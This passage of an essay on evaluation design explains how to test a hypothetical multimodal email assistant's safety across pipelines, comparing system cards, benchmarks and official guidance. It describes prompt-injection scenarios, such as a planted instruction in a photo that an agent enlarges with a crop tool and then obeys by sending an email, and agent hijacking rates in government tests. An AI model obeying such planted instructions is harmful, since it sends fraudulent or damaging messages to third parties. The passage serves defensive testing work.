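The analysis has to use the matching as well. Suppose that, of 630 requests, 227 get an unsafe answer in the first pipeline and 195 in the second. Of these, 79 are unsafe only in the first and 47 only in the second. Calling these two counts $b$ and $c$, the 95% interval for the difference is

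$$\frac{b - c}{n} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

which comes to 5.1 points, with an interval from 1.6 to 8.5. If the developer ignored the matching and treated the same results as two independent samples, the interval would run from about −0.1 to 10.3 and include zero.

Repeated runs also help, but answers to the same request tend to be alike, so 630 requests run three times are not 1,890 independent tests. The developer should average the repeats for each request, then calculate the interval from the 630 averages. Suppose half the variance in the differences comes from random variation between runs. Running each request three times would cut the number of requests needed from 630 to 420, but double the total number of runs from 1,260 to 2,520. If new requests are easy to write, adding more of them is better than repeating runs.

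At least a few repeats are still necessary to measure the run-to-run spread, which can be as large as the effect under study. The pipelines also need to be mixed in random order. If all the direct requests ran on Monday and all the email requests on Friday, any change at the hosting company in between would look like an effect of the email tool.

Comparing five pipelines with direct response also raises the risk of a false positive. If no pipeline had any effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would look significant at the 5% level 23% of the time. The simplest correction is to test each comparison at the 1% level, which raises the number of matched requests needed from about 630 to about 930. Alternatively, the developer can name one main comparison in advance and treat the others as exploratory.

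Rare failures need a different calculation. If none of the 630 harmful requests leads to a completed email, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.5% (3 divided by 630). At that rate, an assistant that receives 10,000 harmful requests a month could send up to about 50 harmful emails.

### Choosing which combinations to run

A real conversation can go through several pipelines at once. The imagined assistant has three possible histories (none, unrelated or leading up to the request), two photo sizes, four crop settings (no tool, a visible but unused tool, a real crop or a blank crop) and three email settings (no tool, a visible tool or an instruction to send). That makes 72 combinations. Testing 630 harmful requests and their twins in every combination would take 90,720 runs before any repeats.

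Changing one setting at a time needs only nine conditions and 11,340 runs, but it can miss failures that need two features together. For example, a planted instruction may be too small to read in the shrunken photo, so the email tool seems safe on its own, as does the crop tool, because cropping can't send anything. With both tools, the model could enlarge the instruction, read it and send the email.

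Software testers often handle this problem with a small set of combinations in which every pair of settings occurs together at least once. For this assistant, 12 combinations are enough. A first pass with 100 harmful requests per combination would take 1,200 runs, which is enough to find a serious problem. A measured rate of 42% on 100 requests has a 95% confidence interval of about 32% to 52%, far above the 8% rate for direct response. The first pass can't show which setting is responsible because several change at once. The developer should then take each bad combination and change one setting at a time.

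The developer should test the 12 combinations in addition to the ones users encounter most, which can be found in the product's logs. I would be wary of relying on traffic alone. A long conversation that ends with a crop and an email may be rare, but it can cause irreversible harm, so it should get a full-size test.

### One score or several

There is a reasonable case for reporting a single score. Someone has to decide whether to release the assistant, and a table of 30 figures lets a company emphasize the flattering ones. A single score with a fixed formula makes this harder and makes versions easier to compare. If the weights match each pipeline's share of real harmful requests, the score can also be read as the share of those requests that end in failure.

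However, weighting by traffic can nearly hide a dangerous pipeline. In the invented results, suppose that 2% of harmful requests ask the assistant to send an email and the rest are split evenly among the other five pipelines. The weighted failure rate is then 8.9%. Even if the email pipeline went from never failing to always failing, the score would rise by only two percentage points. Weighting by traffic also assumes that people will keep using the product as they do now, but someone who wants to send fraudulent email will go straight to the pipeline that sends it.

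For misuse, the worst pipeline's result is therefore usually more informative than the average across pipelines. However, the highest of several noisy results tends to be too high. If six pipelines all had a true rate of 10% and each got 100 separate requests, the highest measured rate would average about 14%. Testing the worst pipeline again on new requests corrects the overestimate.

A sensible compromise is to publish both the weighted average and the worst pipeline's rate, and to set a limit that every pipeline must meet before release. The limit should be much stricter for completed emails than for text.

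### How system cards divide their results

The largest developers already report results for several settings separately. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI reports separate tests for difficult conversations, harmful requests with images, multi-turn attacks, prompt injection and agents. The agent tests score the model's actions as well as its final response. One of them covers chats with connected services, which is close to the imagined assistant. In the multi-turn test, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attacks.

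These results can't show what a tool adds, because the tests use different requests. If a model did better on the image test than on the agent test, the image requests might have been easier. OpenAI also ran the evaluations of challenging prompts and jailbreaks without the safeguards its products place around the model. That is a good way to test the model, but the pipeline people use includes those safeguards.

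Test coverage varies even within one company. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, has sections on both images and agents. The model-safety part of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has a section on images but none on safe completions by agents. A developer building an email assistant on Luna would have particularly good reason to test for this independently.

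Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has separate tests for single harmful requests, harmless requests, conversations, malicious use of coding agents and malicious computer use. It also tests prompt injection separately for coding, computer use and browser use. It has no section specifically on harmful requests that include images. One test compares pipelines with and without the safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's chat app. The instructions improved the model's handling of harmful requests, both in single turns and in conversations.

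Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, shows why it is useful to separate the settings. On the standard safety tests, the model was broadly comparable to Claude Opus 5. As an agent, without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in production, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models evaluated. It also helped with legitimate security tasks at the highest rate, so its low refusal rate may partly reflect a general willingness to act. An average over all the tests could easily have hidden these agent results.

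Anthropic has kept the division since then. The card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 has separate parts on harmful requests, agents and prompt injection, according to the contents listed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### What the public benchmarks leave out

Public benchmarks cover more kinds of harm than the imagined test could, but fewer pipelines. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) combines 50 categories of risk with 13 attack methods and 15 defenses, and tests 18 models. It phrases requests as questions, commands or statements. This distinction is useful for planning because the phrasing alone might change the results if a developer wrote the direct requests as questions and the email requests as commands.

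Their scoring is also more informative than a single label, because a judge rates how harmful an answer is, how closely it matches what the user wanted and how detailed it is. A vague answer about a serious crime and a precise answer about a minor one therefore get different ratings, although each might count as one failure in an ASR. Jia and colleagues argue that aggregate scores often hide rare but very damaging failures, and the email row in the invented table illustrates the same problem.

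Several of the 15 defenses change the pipeline but not the weights, for example by editing the prompt, filtering the answer or replacing the picture with text. The benchmark can therefore compare some pipelines directly. But each test is one text and one image, so the benchmark doesn't cover earlier turns or harmful tool calls.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...*, tested seven models in January 2026. They report results separately for text, images with text, and image generation, and they argue against treating safety as a single number. GPT-5.2's results under attack support this, since it was safe 54% of the time with text alone and 97% with images. These figures come from separate evaluations, not a matched comparison, so they don't show that adding a picture protects the model.

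The summary of the results is also less reliable than the individual figures. Ma and colleagues conclude that all models became substantially less safe under attack, but GPT-5.2's score with images rose from 92% on standard benchmarks to 97% under attack. They used only 100 prompts for each of three text benchmarks. On one of these, Doubao 1.8 scored 95% and GPT-5.2 scored 92%, but the confidence interval for the difference is roughly −4 to 10 points if the samples are treated as independent. The protocol doesn't test models using tools, so it doesn't cover the riskiest part of the imagined assistant.

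VLSU has the best harmless requests of the three, but its main test measures how well models classify requests. A model can recognize that a request is harmful and still help with it. Palaskar and colleagues tested 17 models on classification and only two on refusal. Like OmniSafeBench-MM, VLSU uses single image-text pairs, so a developer could reuse its borderline requests and add the conversations and tools.

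### What official guidance asks for

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closest to requiring tests of this kind. Under the code, developers of the most capable models should evaluate each model as they expect it to be used, with equivalent scaffolding and tool access. By that standard, a direct-response test would not be enough for a model its developer expects people to use as an agent.

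However, this part of the Code covers systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. A fraudulent email to one person is a much smaller harm, and a small company that builds an assistant on someone else's model is usually not the developer the Code addresses. Such a company can find good principles in the Code, but not a test plan.

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published tests of whether planted instructions could hijack an agent. Repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. The institute recommended looking at the success rate for each of the attacker's goals as well as the average, because stealing a file is much more serious than sending a harmless message.

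Inspect, free testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute, keeps the requests, the scaffold and the scoring separate. A developer can write the 630 requests and their twins once, then change only the scaffold to switch from direct response to the crop tool or the simulated email account.
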